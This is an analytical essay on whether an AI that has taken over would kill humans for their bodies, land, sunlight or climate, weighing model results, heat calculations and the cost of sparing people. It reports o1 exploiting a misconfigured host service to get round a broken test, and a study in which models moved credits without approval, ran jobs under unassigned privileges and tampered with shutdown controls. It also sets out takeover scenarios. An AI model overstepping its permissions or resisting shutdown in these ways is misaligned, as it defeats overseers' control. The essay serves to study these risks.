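A non-null action can be very small. An AI could satisfy all three theorems by putting one solar panel in the Sahara, without killing anyone. To conclude that it would strip the planet, you have to apply the argument again to whatever is left, and keep going for as long as the AI gains more from the next item than it loses by taking it.

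Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw that stronger conclusion in discussing the model. They write that an AI with no preferences about a region will strip it of resources "whenever doing so yields net resources". This follows from the rule, but the condition has to be met separately for each item, and it could easily be met for the world's power stations but not for human bodies.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares support this view with figures about land. Each square metre receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds on the order of 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. They find it hard to believe that stripping the biosphere would take more resources than it yields, since people already live off its surplus. This seems right for land and sunlight, but a human body might yield $2.50 worth of electricity, and nobody knows whether an AI's machines could extract it for less than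 that.

The model also leaves out one of the main drawbacks of taking bodies, which is the time it uses. Its AI can act in every region at once, counts only the final state, and can take any number of steps. A real AI might be in more of a hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares stress in their online answer that delay loses resources, because galaxies keep moving out of reach. Such an AI would send its machines wherever they could collect the most, so human bodies would be a low priority. Later on, some of those machines might have nothing better to do, and collecting bodies would then take only a little energy and wear. Time pressure is therefore a better reason for an AI to take bodies late than for it never to take them.

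Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other simplifications in their model. The AI finds the best strategy exactly, which no real machine could do in a complicated world. It stands outside the world it acts on, and regions affect one another only through the resources they supply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are confident that a real AI that roughly maximised something would strip the same regions if it could work out how. They accept that the model can't be used to predict when an AI of limited ability would start behaving that way. They also don't conclude that every powerful AI is dangerous, since their results apply only to one that maximises a score.

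### Would an AI have the right sort of wants?

Gallow, the philosopher who argues that a thing can be worth having without being worth pursuing, has a more basic objection, which is that such models describe what he calls "small world" decisions, in which the possible outcomes don't include the AI's own choice. In the Bit Universe, for instance, the AI cares about the final bits and can't care how they got that way. He argues that real decisions are "grand world" ones, in which an agent can have preferences about what it does as well as what results. An AI that loves calculating digits of pi might prefer not to stop and repurpose anyone's atoms. Anyone who leaves such preferences out is assuming part of the conclusion.

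Gallow puts them back in and draws the AI's desires at random, on three assumptions:

1. Before you learn anything about the AI's desires, you expect every possible world to satisfy them equally well.
2. A world is as likely to beat that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount.
3. Learning how much the AI likes some worlds tells you nothing about how much it likes the others.

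On these assumptions, the AI is as likely to prefer taking the resources as leaving them, and the same holds for any other two options. With more than two options the chances can differ, but each of n options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is a quarter for three options and an eighth for four.

If Gallow also assumes that the random desires follow a bell curve, options with more predictable results are more likely to be the best. An option certain to lead to one world has that world's value, which may be extremely high or low, while an option that could lead to many worlds has an average of their values, which is usually middling and so seldom the best. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally makes results more predictable, so this effect doesn't favour it.

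Gallow's results don't contradict Theorem 2. An AI will collect a resource if the resource would serve its unmet wants and the AI dislikes nothing about collecting it. Gallow's argument is about how often random desires would meet these conditions.

Commenters on an online draft of Gallow's article made two good objections. One pointed out that the fifty-fifty result compares two complete plans, when the question is how the best plan overall is likely to begin. Suppose there are 100 plans, 99 of which start by gathering resources, and each is equally likely to be the best. Any two are evenly matched, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the best one starts by gathering resources.

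The commenter gave a more realistic example. An AI makes small changes to a list of 1,000 numbers over a million steps, and it can use its first step to get technology that makes every later change ten times larger. That seems like an excellent first move for most random goals. Gallow replied that two biases would work in opposite directions. More plans begin with such a move, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be larger. The commenter then suggested removing both biases by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions fixed. Neither of them calculated the probabilities.

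The commenter seems to be right about the fifty-fifty result. Gallow's own finding that random desires favour choices which open up more choices is a version of the same point. But he gives a good example of why this isn't the same as favouring power or survival. In it, an AI chooses between a safe exit and a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Most possible plans involve playing at least once, so an AI with random desires will probably play.

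The other objection is that the third assumption is unrealistic, because it implies that an AI that loves a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than any other AI to love a world with a million and one. One commenter rejected random goals altogether, arguing that only the distribution of goals that actual training produces matters, and that it is far from obvious that this distribution is dangerous.

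Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but he thinks the claim may have little predictive value, because you can't always rank an agent's options by power until you know its goals. He thinks it has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The dispute about bodies concerns such agents, because it assumes an AI takeover.

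*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes, much as Gallow does, between what is useful and what is worth pursuing. It adds that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. In the rule, those other goals would add to c or k. An indifferent AI has no goal that protects people, so this objection is mostly a reason to doubt that real AIs would be indifferent.

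### AIs that stop at enough

Theorem 2 also would not apply to an AI whose wants could be fully satisfied. Such an AI might need only a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the Sun's light alone. Yudkowsky discusses this possibility in the second half of his sunlight essay.

His short answer is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. Similarly, some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but Elon Musk kept going. This argument is strong as long as companies can keep trying, because a single AI that doesn't stop would be enough, unless something else stopped it.

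Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. His example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. OpenAI had set it to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control service on the host machine, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky compares this persistence to that of Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without feeling anything about pawns. A version that gave pawns away whenever it was sure of winning would be no simpler to build.

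The o1 and Stockfish examples show persistence in pursuing a goal, but they are poor examples of unlimited wants. OpenAI reports that o1 got hold of the text it had been told to find, and does not mention it collecting anything else. Stockfish plays for gains as small as a single pawn, but only within the game it is playing.

Yudkowsky also sketches two technical arguments. The first is that a lazy AI might find it easiest to reach its modest goal by building another AI that isn't lazy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have the same worry about agents that accept any plan above a set standard. The second is that if training gave an AI a hundred assorted wants, a little more energy could probably always satisfy at least one of them slightly better. That would make g greater than zero even for the last scrap of energy in the solar system, but the AI would still leave the scrap behind if collecting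 it would lose the AI more than it gained.

### Tests on current models

Experiments could partly answer whether trained models gather more resources than they need, but most so far have measured something else. In the typical experiments that *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes, researchers ask an AI to beat Stockfish and see whether it cheats by altering the board, or tell it to shut down and see whether it sabotages the command.

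In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) came closer. They gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Three of the shortcuts involved resources. A model could move cloud-computing credits from another team without the finance department's approval, run a job under an account with privileges it hadn't been assigned, or draw on a restricted reserve to make an audit pass. The others included tampering with shutdown controls and overriding a maintenance pause. Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

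The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases: the credit transfer, the maintenance pause and one about a machine due for decommissioning. The other two resource tasks therefore contributed few.

Whether the model needed the shortcut mattered most. In the basic version, which forbade the shortcut but left the official route open, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

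In the credit task, the official route was blocked while the team was still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up on the three tasks that had produced most of the cases, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added either a reminder of the policy or an approved way for the models to report that they were stuck.

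Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results don't confirm instrumental convergence, because they recorded only behaviour and can't determine the models' ultimate goals. The tasks were short and simulated, with no live users and no irreversible consequences. A few models remarked that they might be in a test, and others may have suspected it without saying so. No model was in a position to take over anything, so the models' restraint may be weak evidence of how an AI would behave if nobody could punish it or switch it off.

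Two other versions of the tasks bear more directly on small gains. The rules permitted the shortcut in both. The models took it in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task, and in about one when it didn't. So even with permission, these models almost never took things they had no use for. This is what you would expect from an AI that wants nothing beyond its task. A model with an open-ended want for credits would have had a use for them in both versions.

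## The view that people would die from losing land, sunlight and a livable climate

Some defenders of the warning think it doesn't matter how valuable a body is. In an online discussion of whether a powerful AI would leave for space, one commenter expected people to die as a side effect. The commenter thought the AI would change the living world until people couldn't survive in it, as people have already done to many other species. The same commenter called it trivially false that an AI would want the atoms in your body in particular, and compared that idea to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines use people as a power source.

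*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the same claim in general terms. If AIs held effectively all power and nothing motivated them to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. People need farmland, sunlight and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, and an AI could take or ruin any of these without touching anyone's body.

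### Land

Farms covered 48 million square kilometres in 2023, more than a third of the world's land, according to *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), a release from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Crops took up about 16 million of that and pasture the rest. GeoRank, a site that compares countries, puts the world's population at 8.27 billion, so there are about 5,800 square metres of farmland per person, including 1,900 of cropland. Feeding a person therefore uses more than 10,000 times as much ground as that person takes up when standing.

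Homes need far less land than farming. Ritchie (2019), in *50% of all land in the world is used to produce food*, estimates that farming takes up half of the world's habitable land, which excludes ice and desert, and that towns and other built-up areas take up 1 per cent.

People could live more densely than they do now. Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, thinks that an AI whose goals conflicted with people's would be more likely to negotiate than to fight. One reply to him argued that people would be asking for a lot, because even at the density of Bangladesh they would need over 5 per cent of the world's land. At 1,300 people per square kilometre, the density in that reply, the area is

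8.27 × 10⁹ ÷ 1,300 ≈ 6.4 million square kilometres,

or 4.3 per cent of all land. Worldometer's *Bangladesh Population (LIVE)* now gives a density of 1,350, which lowers the result to 4.1 per cent. The claim is therefore slightly too high for all land, though the figure is about 6 per cent of habitable land.

The reply was about housing and made no separate allowance for food. Bangladesh's density figure includes its fields as well as its towns, but few countries have such fertile, well-watered soil, and Bangladesh still imports some of its food. The world's cropland alone is two and a half times the area in the calculation. Factories could perhaps make food on much less land, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to build them.

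An AI could use cropland to generate solar power. On Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for sunlight, solar panels that turned a fifth of it into electricity would produce about 45 kilowatts from one person's share of cropland, averaged over day and night. By the earlier estimate, burning that person in a power station would yield about 50 kilowatt-hours, once. The panels would produce that much roughly every hour.

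Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how people could lose their farmland without anybody wanting them dead. In their scenario, robots gain legal rights, overtake people at nearly all paid work and become the main producers and consumers. In more and more regions, it then becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than to grow food. Toxic pollution also rises in some places, since it doesn't bother the machines. Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects. (The machines do kill some violent protesters deliberately, but the scenario doesn't need them to.)

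Critch and Tsimerman offer this only as a possibility, but the economics are fairly plausible. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a hectare completely covered in solar panels would produce about $100,000 worth of electricity a year, while a hectare of wheat brings in about $1,000. Farmers still grow wheat because panels are expensive and people's demand for electricity is limited. An economy of machines that kept building more machines might have no such limit on demand.

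The AI would have other places to put panels, however. About 19 per cent of the world's land is desert, bare rock and the like. With the same panels and the same sunlight, that area would supply some 30 times as much energy as people use today. The oceans are larger still. In AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast of how AI might develop, a robot economy fills its special industrial zones and large parts of the ocean before it spreads into land where people live. It then expands around people for about three months, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and panels. The AI in charge then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because they are in the way, before they could starve.

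### Heat

Even an economy that took no farmland could make the planet too hot for people. Almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, however clean the source. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how this heat would affect an Earth-like planet whose inhabitants kept using more energy.

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and has to radiate the same amount back into space. If machines release extra heat, the surface warms until the planet radiates that away too. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a small rise in temperature disposes of a lot of heat. If f is the waste heat divided by the absorbed sunlight, and T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), Balbi and Lingam's formula comes to

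ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + f)^¼ − 1].

For waste heat equal to a tenth of the absorbed sunlight,

ΔT = 288 × (1.1^¼ − 1) ≈ 6.9 degrees.

People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. A tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 600 times as much. Energy use would have to double a little over nine times to reach that level.

Balbi and Lingam consider three danger points. Some ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of 6 degrees could cause a worldwide collapse in biodiversity. At 12 degrees, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. At about 42 degrees the planet may enter a moist greenhouse state, in which it gradually loses its water to space. The same formula gives the energy use at which each would occur:

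| Warming | Danger | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | Collapse of biodiversity | 9% | 500 | 9 |
| 12 degrees | Much of the Earth too hot for people | 18% | 1,050 | 10 |
| 42 degrees | Loss of the oceans | 72% | 4,300 | 12 |

These results probably understate the warming. The formula assumes a fixed atmosphere, but warmer air carries more water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on forecasts for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 degrees, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54.

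How soon this would happen depends on how fast industry grows. The human economy doubles roughly every 20 years, so the nine doublings to the 6-degree point would take about 180 years. AI 2027 suggests that a fully robotic economy could double in about a year, since a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. It suggests that the doubling time could perhaps eventually fall to a few weeks, which is how fast some plants and insects double. Nine doublings would take nine years at one a year, or about six months at one every three weeks. The car factory is weak evidence for either rate, since it depends on mines, steelworks and chip plants that it doesn't reproduce. But even a doubling time of five years would bring serious heating within a human lifetime.

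The amount of warming also depends on the source of the energy. Fission, fusion and fossil fuels release, as heat, energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, and add heat only by reflecting less of it than the ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black panel adds about 0.3 watts of heat for every watt it absorbs. By their formula, covering all the world's land with such panels would warm the planet by 8 or 9 degrees. This estimate is too high, because clouds would still reflect much of the light before it reached the panels.

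Solar panels that were 20% efficient and covered all of Earth's land would supply only about 170 times today's energy use, well short of the 600 times in the worked example. An AI that relied on solar power on Earth would therefore threaten people's farmland before its waste heat became lethal. An AI that used fusion, or power beamed down from space, might have little use for farmland, but its waste heat could still overheat people.

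### The oceans as coolant

The online answer from If Anyone Builds It gives the oceans as one reason an AI would use up the Earth, since it could boil them off to cool its computers. Redwood Research's list of ways industrial expansion could kill people also includes boiling the oceans.

Seawater would be useful for cooling, and there are about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of it. But running cold water through a data centre only moves the heat into the sea. The Earth can shed large amounts of heat only by radiating it into space, so the oceans could store an AI's waste heat for a while but not get rid of it.

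Heat released at 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts into the top hundred metres of the sea would warm that layer by a degree in less than five months. At the same rate, the whole ocean, if well mixed, would take about 15 years to warm by a degree. So an AI that sent its heat into deep water, and could keep the warmed water from rising, might delay the damage to the climate by decades, which could protect people for a time.

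Boiling the oceans is much harder. Heating the water and turning it to steam takes about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, which at the same power would take nearly 10,000 years, even if no heat escaped into space. To do it in a century, the AI would need ten times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, or about 16 doublings from today's energy use. People would be in deadly danger after nine or ten doublings. The claim about coolant is a reasonable guess about what an AI might do with cold water, but the boiling would come far too late to kill anyone, unless the AI was already protecting people from the heat.

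### Sunlight

A Dyson swarm could kill people by blocking sunlight, even if the AI built no industry on Earth. Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that an AI could leave that share alone and lose almost nothing, but it could also block the light without noticing.

The swarm's effect on the Earth would depend on where its collectors are and what they do with the energy. The Earth would freeze, as in Soares's example, if the swarm were inside the Earth's orbit, blocked the sunlight and sent its waste heat elsewhere. If the swarm used its energy for computing, it would give off nearly all of it as infrared radiation. If the collectors radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth might stay fairly warm, but people would still lose their crops because plants can't grow on infrared.

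Simple geometry suggests how much effort it would take to keep a gap open for the Earth's sunlight. A collector halfway between the Earth and the Sun would orbit the Sun every 129 days and pass the Earth about every 200. Because the Sun is so much wider than the Earth, the beam that lights the whole planet is about 700,000 kilometres across at that distance. A collector crossing the middle of the beam would take about seven hours, and could let the light past by turning edge-on. The gap would let out about five millionths of the Sun's output. Most of that light would miss the Earth, but collectors further out could catch it.

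Infrared is harder to deal with. If the gap were open and the remaining collectors radiated evenly, the Earth would receive its normal sunlight and about as much energy again in infrared. That would be enough, by Balbi and Lingam's formula, to push the Earth past the moist greenhouse point unless the AI aimed the heat elsewhere.

Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit wouldn't block its sunlight, but they could heat the planet. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that only a structure extending beyond the Earth's orbit could let life continue here while keeping its solar cells cool enough to work well. A complete sphere of this kind would warm the Earth by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A partial one, 2.13 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, would capture 4 per cent of the Sun's power,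 over 700 billion times as much as people use today, and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees. It would take 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about a fifth of the mass of Mars.

So a large swarm would not necessarily kill everyone, but an AI that wanted the other 96 per cent of the sunlight would have no reason to stop at a partial swarm.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a much more important danger than the swarm, and a more intuitively plausible one. The number of doublings in power production supports him. Waste heat would become dangerous after about nine doublings from today's level, while matching the output of Peters's partial swarm would take nearly 40. At one doubling a year, people would face lethal heat some 30 years before a swarm of that size became a concern. At one every three weeks, the gap would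 be less than two years.

### Would industry leave for space first?

That comparison assumes that the first nine or ten doublings take place on Earth. If industry moved into space after five doublings, its waste heat would have warmed Earth by only about 0.4 degrees, and later growth would not add to that warming.

Balbi and Lingam think a technological species could avoid overheating its planet by generating power and shedding heat over a much larger area in space, or by moving its heaviest industries to worlds that were already uninhabitable. The move would be easier for machines than for people, since machines don't need air, food or a return trip. Asteroids are also convenient to mine because their weak gravity makes material easy to remove. The asteroid belt has about two million times the mass of everything people have built.

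Another commenter in the discussion of whether an AI would leave for space argued that, with molecular nanotechnology, it could take 99 per cent of the Earth's raw materials and all the rest of the solar system and still leave plenty for everyone now alive. If "raw materials" means the ores and fuels that industry uses, this seems right, because people live on a thin layer at the surface. The claim wouldn't hold for 99 per cent of the planet's mass, because what remained would have less mass than the Moon and couldn't hold an atmosphere, so somebody would have to build sealed habitats for people to live in.

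The case that an AI would leave Earth early is weaker than the case that it would leave eventually. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* estimates that a swarm based around Mars could match the Earth's 2019 power use within fifty years. An AI might build much faster than the paper's human engineers, but it could presumably also build faster on Earth, which already has factories, power stations and mines. A commenter on the other side pointed out that mining companies still dig in Australia even though the asteroid belt contains far more metal.

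In AI 2027, the robot economy spreads over the Earth first. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tonnes of material and made rings of satellites around the Sun. If that material came from the Earth, lifting each trillion tonnes out of the Earth's gravity would take at least 6 × 10²² joules, about a hundred years of the world's present energy use. The energy needed is a good reason to get material from asteroids instead, but the AI would need a large industry somewhere before it could get much material from either source.

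An AI could also work both in space and on Earth. Solar panels over a wheat field would produce just as much power if the AI was also working in space. The commenter who mentioned Australia asked why an AI that had taken 99 per cent of what people live on would leave the last 1 per cent, unless its goals included a limit. An AI indifferent to people would leave that part only if taking it required more effort than it was worth.

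A few people could survive for a while in steep valleys or on remote islands, if that land were so hard to develop that machines built elsewhere first. Most farmland, though, is flat, cleared and close to roads, which makes it good building land.

An AI would also have reason to limit the heat, because solar cells and computers work better when cool. But machines can run at temperatures that would kill people. The average temperature at the moist greenhouse threshold is about 57°C, which is hotter than ideal for a computer but manageable. Balbi and Lingam mention reflecting sunlight away from the Earth as a remedy. This would suit machines that ran on fusion, but people would have less light for their crops.

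So for an indifferent AI with open-ended goals, moving industry into space is mainly a reason to expect a delay. The Earth might stay habitable for years or decades, or much longer if nothing on it was worth coming back for. Redwood Research adds that some AIs might not want rapid industrial expansion at all. But if several AIs shared power, a single AI that wanted it could cause it, unless the others agreed on a limit or fought to stop it.

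## The view that a slight reason would be enough to spare people

An AI might wreck the Earth for a very small gain, but the smaller the gain, the less it would take to make the AI hold back. This argument is central to Paul Christiano's 2023 reply to Soares. Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for people might kill them for resources, though he thinks several other causes of death are more likely. He guesses that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, could decide what the AI does.

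Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend much more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A billionth would be $100,000 a year. In terms of the rule that an AI takes a resource if g > c + k, his point is that g is so small that almost any k would be enough to spare people.

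Ryan Greenblatt developed the argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Redwood Research published in autumn 2025, during the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He calls the notes low-effort and his figures are guesses, but he distinguishes several ways an AI could spare people, which differ a lot in how much the AI would have to give up.

### What sparing people would cost

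Power is a very small part of the cost. Yudkowsky's 800 gigawatts for everyone alive is a minute fraction of what the Sun gives off:

8 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

This covers only the energy that bodies use. Growing food, cleaning air and heating homes would take more, but everything people do today uses only about 25 times as much, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that keeping people alive would take little of an AI's resources, but disagree about whether an AI would want to do it.

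Delay costs much more than power. Space is expanding, so every year some galaxies pass permanently out of reach of anything that sets out from here. The philosopher Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would therefore lose

1 ÷ (5 × 10⁹ × 12) = 1 ÷ (6 × 10¹⁰),

or one part in 60 billion. The part of space that we could still influence is what Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, so a year's delay loses about four galaxies, and a month's delay a third of one, or some 17 billion stars. A single star is trivial by comparison. Greenblatt thinks an AI could give people a whole star a few decades after the takeover for far less than 10⁻²⁰ of its resources.

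Greenblatt thinks the way to spare people that uses the fewest resources is to upload them, which might take about a trillionth of what the AI has. He counts this as survival only if people consent or would be content with it on reflection, and he counts people whose uploads never run as dead. At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of less than two days, a short time in which to scan eight billion brains. Greenblatt later wrote that uploading and sheltering people would cause similar delays, because the AI has to round everyone up either way. Uploading may therefore use only slightly fewer resources than sheltering.

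Keeping people's bodies alive would require shelters. Greenblatt imagines an AI expanding at full speed until it has enough industry to build them. It then moves people in, pausing its expansion if the damage outside would kill those still waiting. Once everyone is inside, it could carry on expanding and boil the oceans. He expects this to delay the AI by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. A month seems optimistic, since the AI would have to move about 275 million people a day, some 20 times as many as the world's airlines carry. It might do better to build the shelters where people already live.

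Of these policies, preserving the Earth would delay the AI the most, because it would have to do more of its early building on the Moon, Mercury or the asteroids. Greenblatt expects a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He adds that the delay would be hours or days if AI technology advanced as fast as MIRI expects, which he finds implausible.

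| Delay | Fraction of resources lost at Ord's rate | The same fraction of humanity's income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 44 trillion | $2 a year |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | $1,700 a year |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | $20,000 a year |
| 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion | $60,000 a year |

All of these losses are below a billionth, Greenblatt's rough upper limit on the loss from preserving the Earth. A delay would have to last five years to cause a loss of a billionth.

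The figures apply to an AI that wants distant galaxies and can reach them. An AI that wanted only the planets' matter would give up 0.23 per cent of it by leaving the Earth alone, more than two million times the fraction Greenblatt has in mind. It could still spare the matter for shelters, which are tiny compared with a planet.

### A fraction or a fixed price

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that a slight preference for people would usually achieve nothing, because even a billionth of the affectable universe is about 20 galaxies. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that liked people slightly would compare the Earth with everything else it could do with a galaxy, and would choose the galaxy. The commenter thought people would benefit only if the AI had strongly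 diminishing returns or a taste for variety.

Greenblatt replied that he means something different by a slight motive. He means that the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive, however much that turned out to be. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people, because it would treat the matter they were using like any other matter. But he points out that people don't care only about the final arrangement. Even someone who tries to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get an extra galaxy.

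In a comment under the notes on Redwood Research's site, a reader described an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it 8 billion units, the value of 8 million stars. The reader said this AI would slow its industrial expansion to avoid killing them.

An AI that put this fixed value on each human life would certainly give up the Sun to spare people. But at Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose it 17 billion stars, about 2,000 times the value it puts on everyone's lives combined, so it would wait roughly 20 minutes. It could leave people the Sun for ever and still refuse to slow down while they reached a shelter.

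Another commenter estimated how much computing an AI would give up by keeping people alive. On a rough estimate of the physical limits, a kilogram of matter could perform 10³⁵ operations a second. If an 80-kilogram person needs 100 times that weight in supplies and surroundings, that matter could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations in each second of the person's life, which would take all the computers that now exist 3 billion years. The commenter thought this ruled out keeping people in biological form. But eight tonnes for every person alive is only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the mass of the planets, so the loss would be negligible to an AI that was willing to spend a fixed fraction of its resources.

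People disagree about whether an advanced AI would have that kind of concern. One critic thought it very unlikely, because a mind that ignored the size of what it was giving up would make bad decisions elsewhere. Greenblatt doesn't think it obvious that advanced minds would value matter in proportion to its amount at the scale of galaxies. Human behaviour gives him some support, though no human has ever faced a choice at that scale.

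### Concern left over from training

An AI might care about people a little. Christiano thinks preferences form messily and that there are many ways to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created you. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all. Greenblatt thinks such a small preference could appear in AIs that companies trained only as carefully as their business required. In a later comment he gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. At Ord's rate, a ten-billionth corresponds to a delay of six months. The reader with the example about stars put the chance of suitable concern at about 1 per cent.

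Soares thinks hardly any of this concern would last. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, the problem of getting AIs to want what their makers intend. He means what the AI would want once it had become as capable as possible and thought its goals through. An AI that behaves kindly now might turn out to want something that only resembles kindness.

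In the discussion below the essay, someone asked why existing language models, which seem to care about people, weren't evidence against his view. Soares replied that being able to predict what a caring person would say isn't much evidence of caring. He added that monkeys are good at passing on their genes but have no concept of genetic fitness that you could get them to maximise. The questioner pointed out that developers train models further after they have learned to predict text, which makes them favour some kinds of answer, and argued that a model that already understands human concepts should be easier to aim at the right one. Soares agreed that an AI would probably understand what people value, but doubted that training would make it care about that rather than about one of the many similar things it would also understand, such as what people think they want.

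He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he thinks it might satisfy that concern by making an improved version of them. In the same way, people who want to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and the animals now alive might not recognise the result. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared the AI to somebody who wants a pet and settles for a plush toy. The reader who gave the 1 per cent estimate imagined crude simulated humans who say "amazing work" all day.

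This objection is strong if the AI cares about humans as a kind of thing. It is weaker if the AI respects what existing beings want, which is the motive Greenblatt has in mind. A commenter on Soares's essay described this as respect for boundaries, which an AI might absorb from human culture. An AI with this motive would not want to create people if none existed, but it would leave existing people alone. A replica would not satisfy it, because the original people would still object to being killed.

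Greenblatt asked what humans would do if they met aliens who wanted to keep living on their own planet instead of becoming computers. He doubted that we would do anything as bad as killing them. A critic responded by imagining a planet of conscious creatures who love paperclips and plan to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. The critic predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. That may be right, and it shows that our respect for other beings' wishes has limits. But these humans would want to intervene to save the children, not to use their atoms.

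Critics also said that respect for the wishes of existing beings is a very specific thing for an AI to have. One argued that if AIs were likely to acquire it by default, alignment would be nearly solved, since researchers would only have to strengthen it. Greenblatt replies that humans acquired it anyway. This is some evidence, but humans are one species, and they evolved among others who could retaliate.

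A concern that extended beyond people could also take a lot of resources to act on. If an AI cared as much about each whale or chimpanzee as about each person, it might have to preserve whole ecosystems rather than just shelter people. Greenblatt accepted the point but thought an AI would probably care more about people's preferences.

### Workers and trading partners

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if they were useful. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out the risk that the AI will break down. A real AI would depend on chips, power stations and supply chains that people maintain, and it might not fully understand them. If it destroyed the wrong thing, it could kill itself, so Neyer concludes that it might be extremely gentle with the people around it.

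Neyer had worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, where it was very hard to get a robot to re-seat an optical cable dependably. A person can do that job, learn others, recover from injuries, and run on about 90 watts. He asks why an AI would risk replacing such workers with robots made from scarcer materials.

The commenter Richard Ngo thought this was a good argument against killing people suddenly but not against gradually automating their work. He also pointed out that many rulers have got cheap labour by enslaving people rather than by being kind to them. Donald Hobson replied that robots could take ten times as long as people over a job, provided they were reliable, because an AI could wait. He thought even a million years was short on a cosmic scale. At Ord's rate, a delay that long would lose about one part in 5,000, far more than building shelters would, but an AI that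 was afraid of breaking down might accept it. Neyer asked in response what gradual replacement would look like. His argument could protect people for as long as an AI needed them, which might be a long time if robots stayed clumsy.

Trade might seem to offer longer protection, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In the sunlight essay that MIRI reposted, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Each wants 30 of both:

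| | Hours without trade | Hours with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 |

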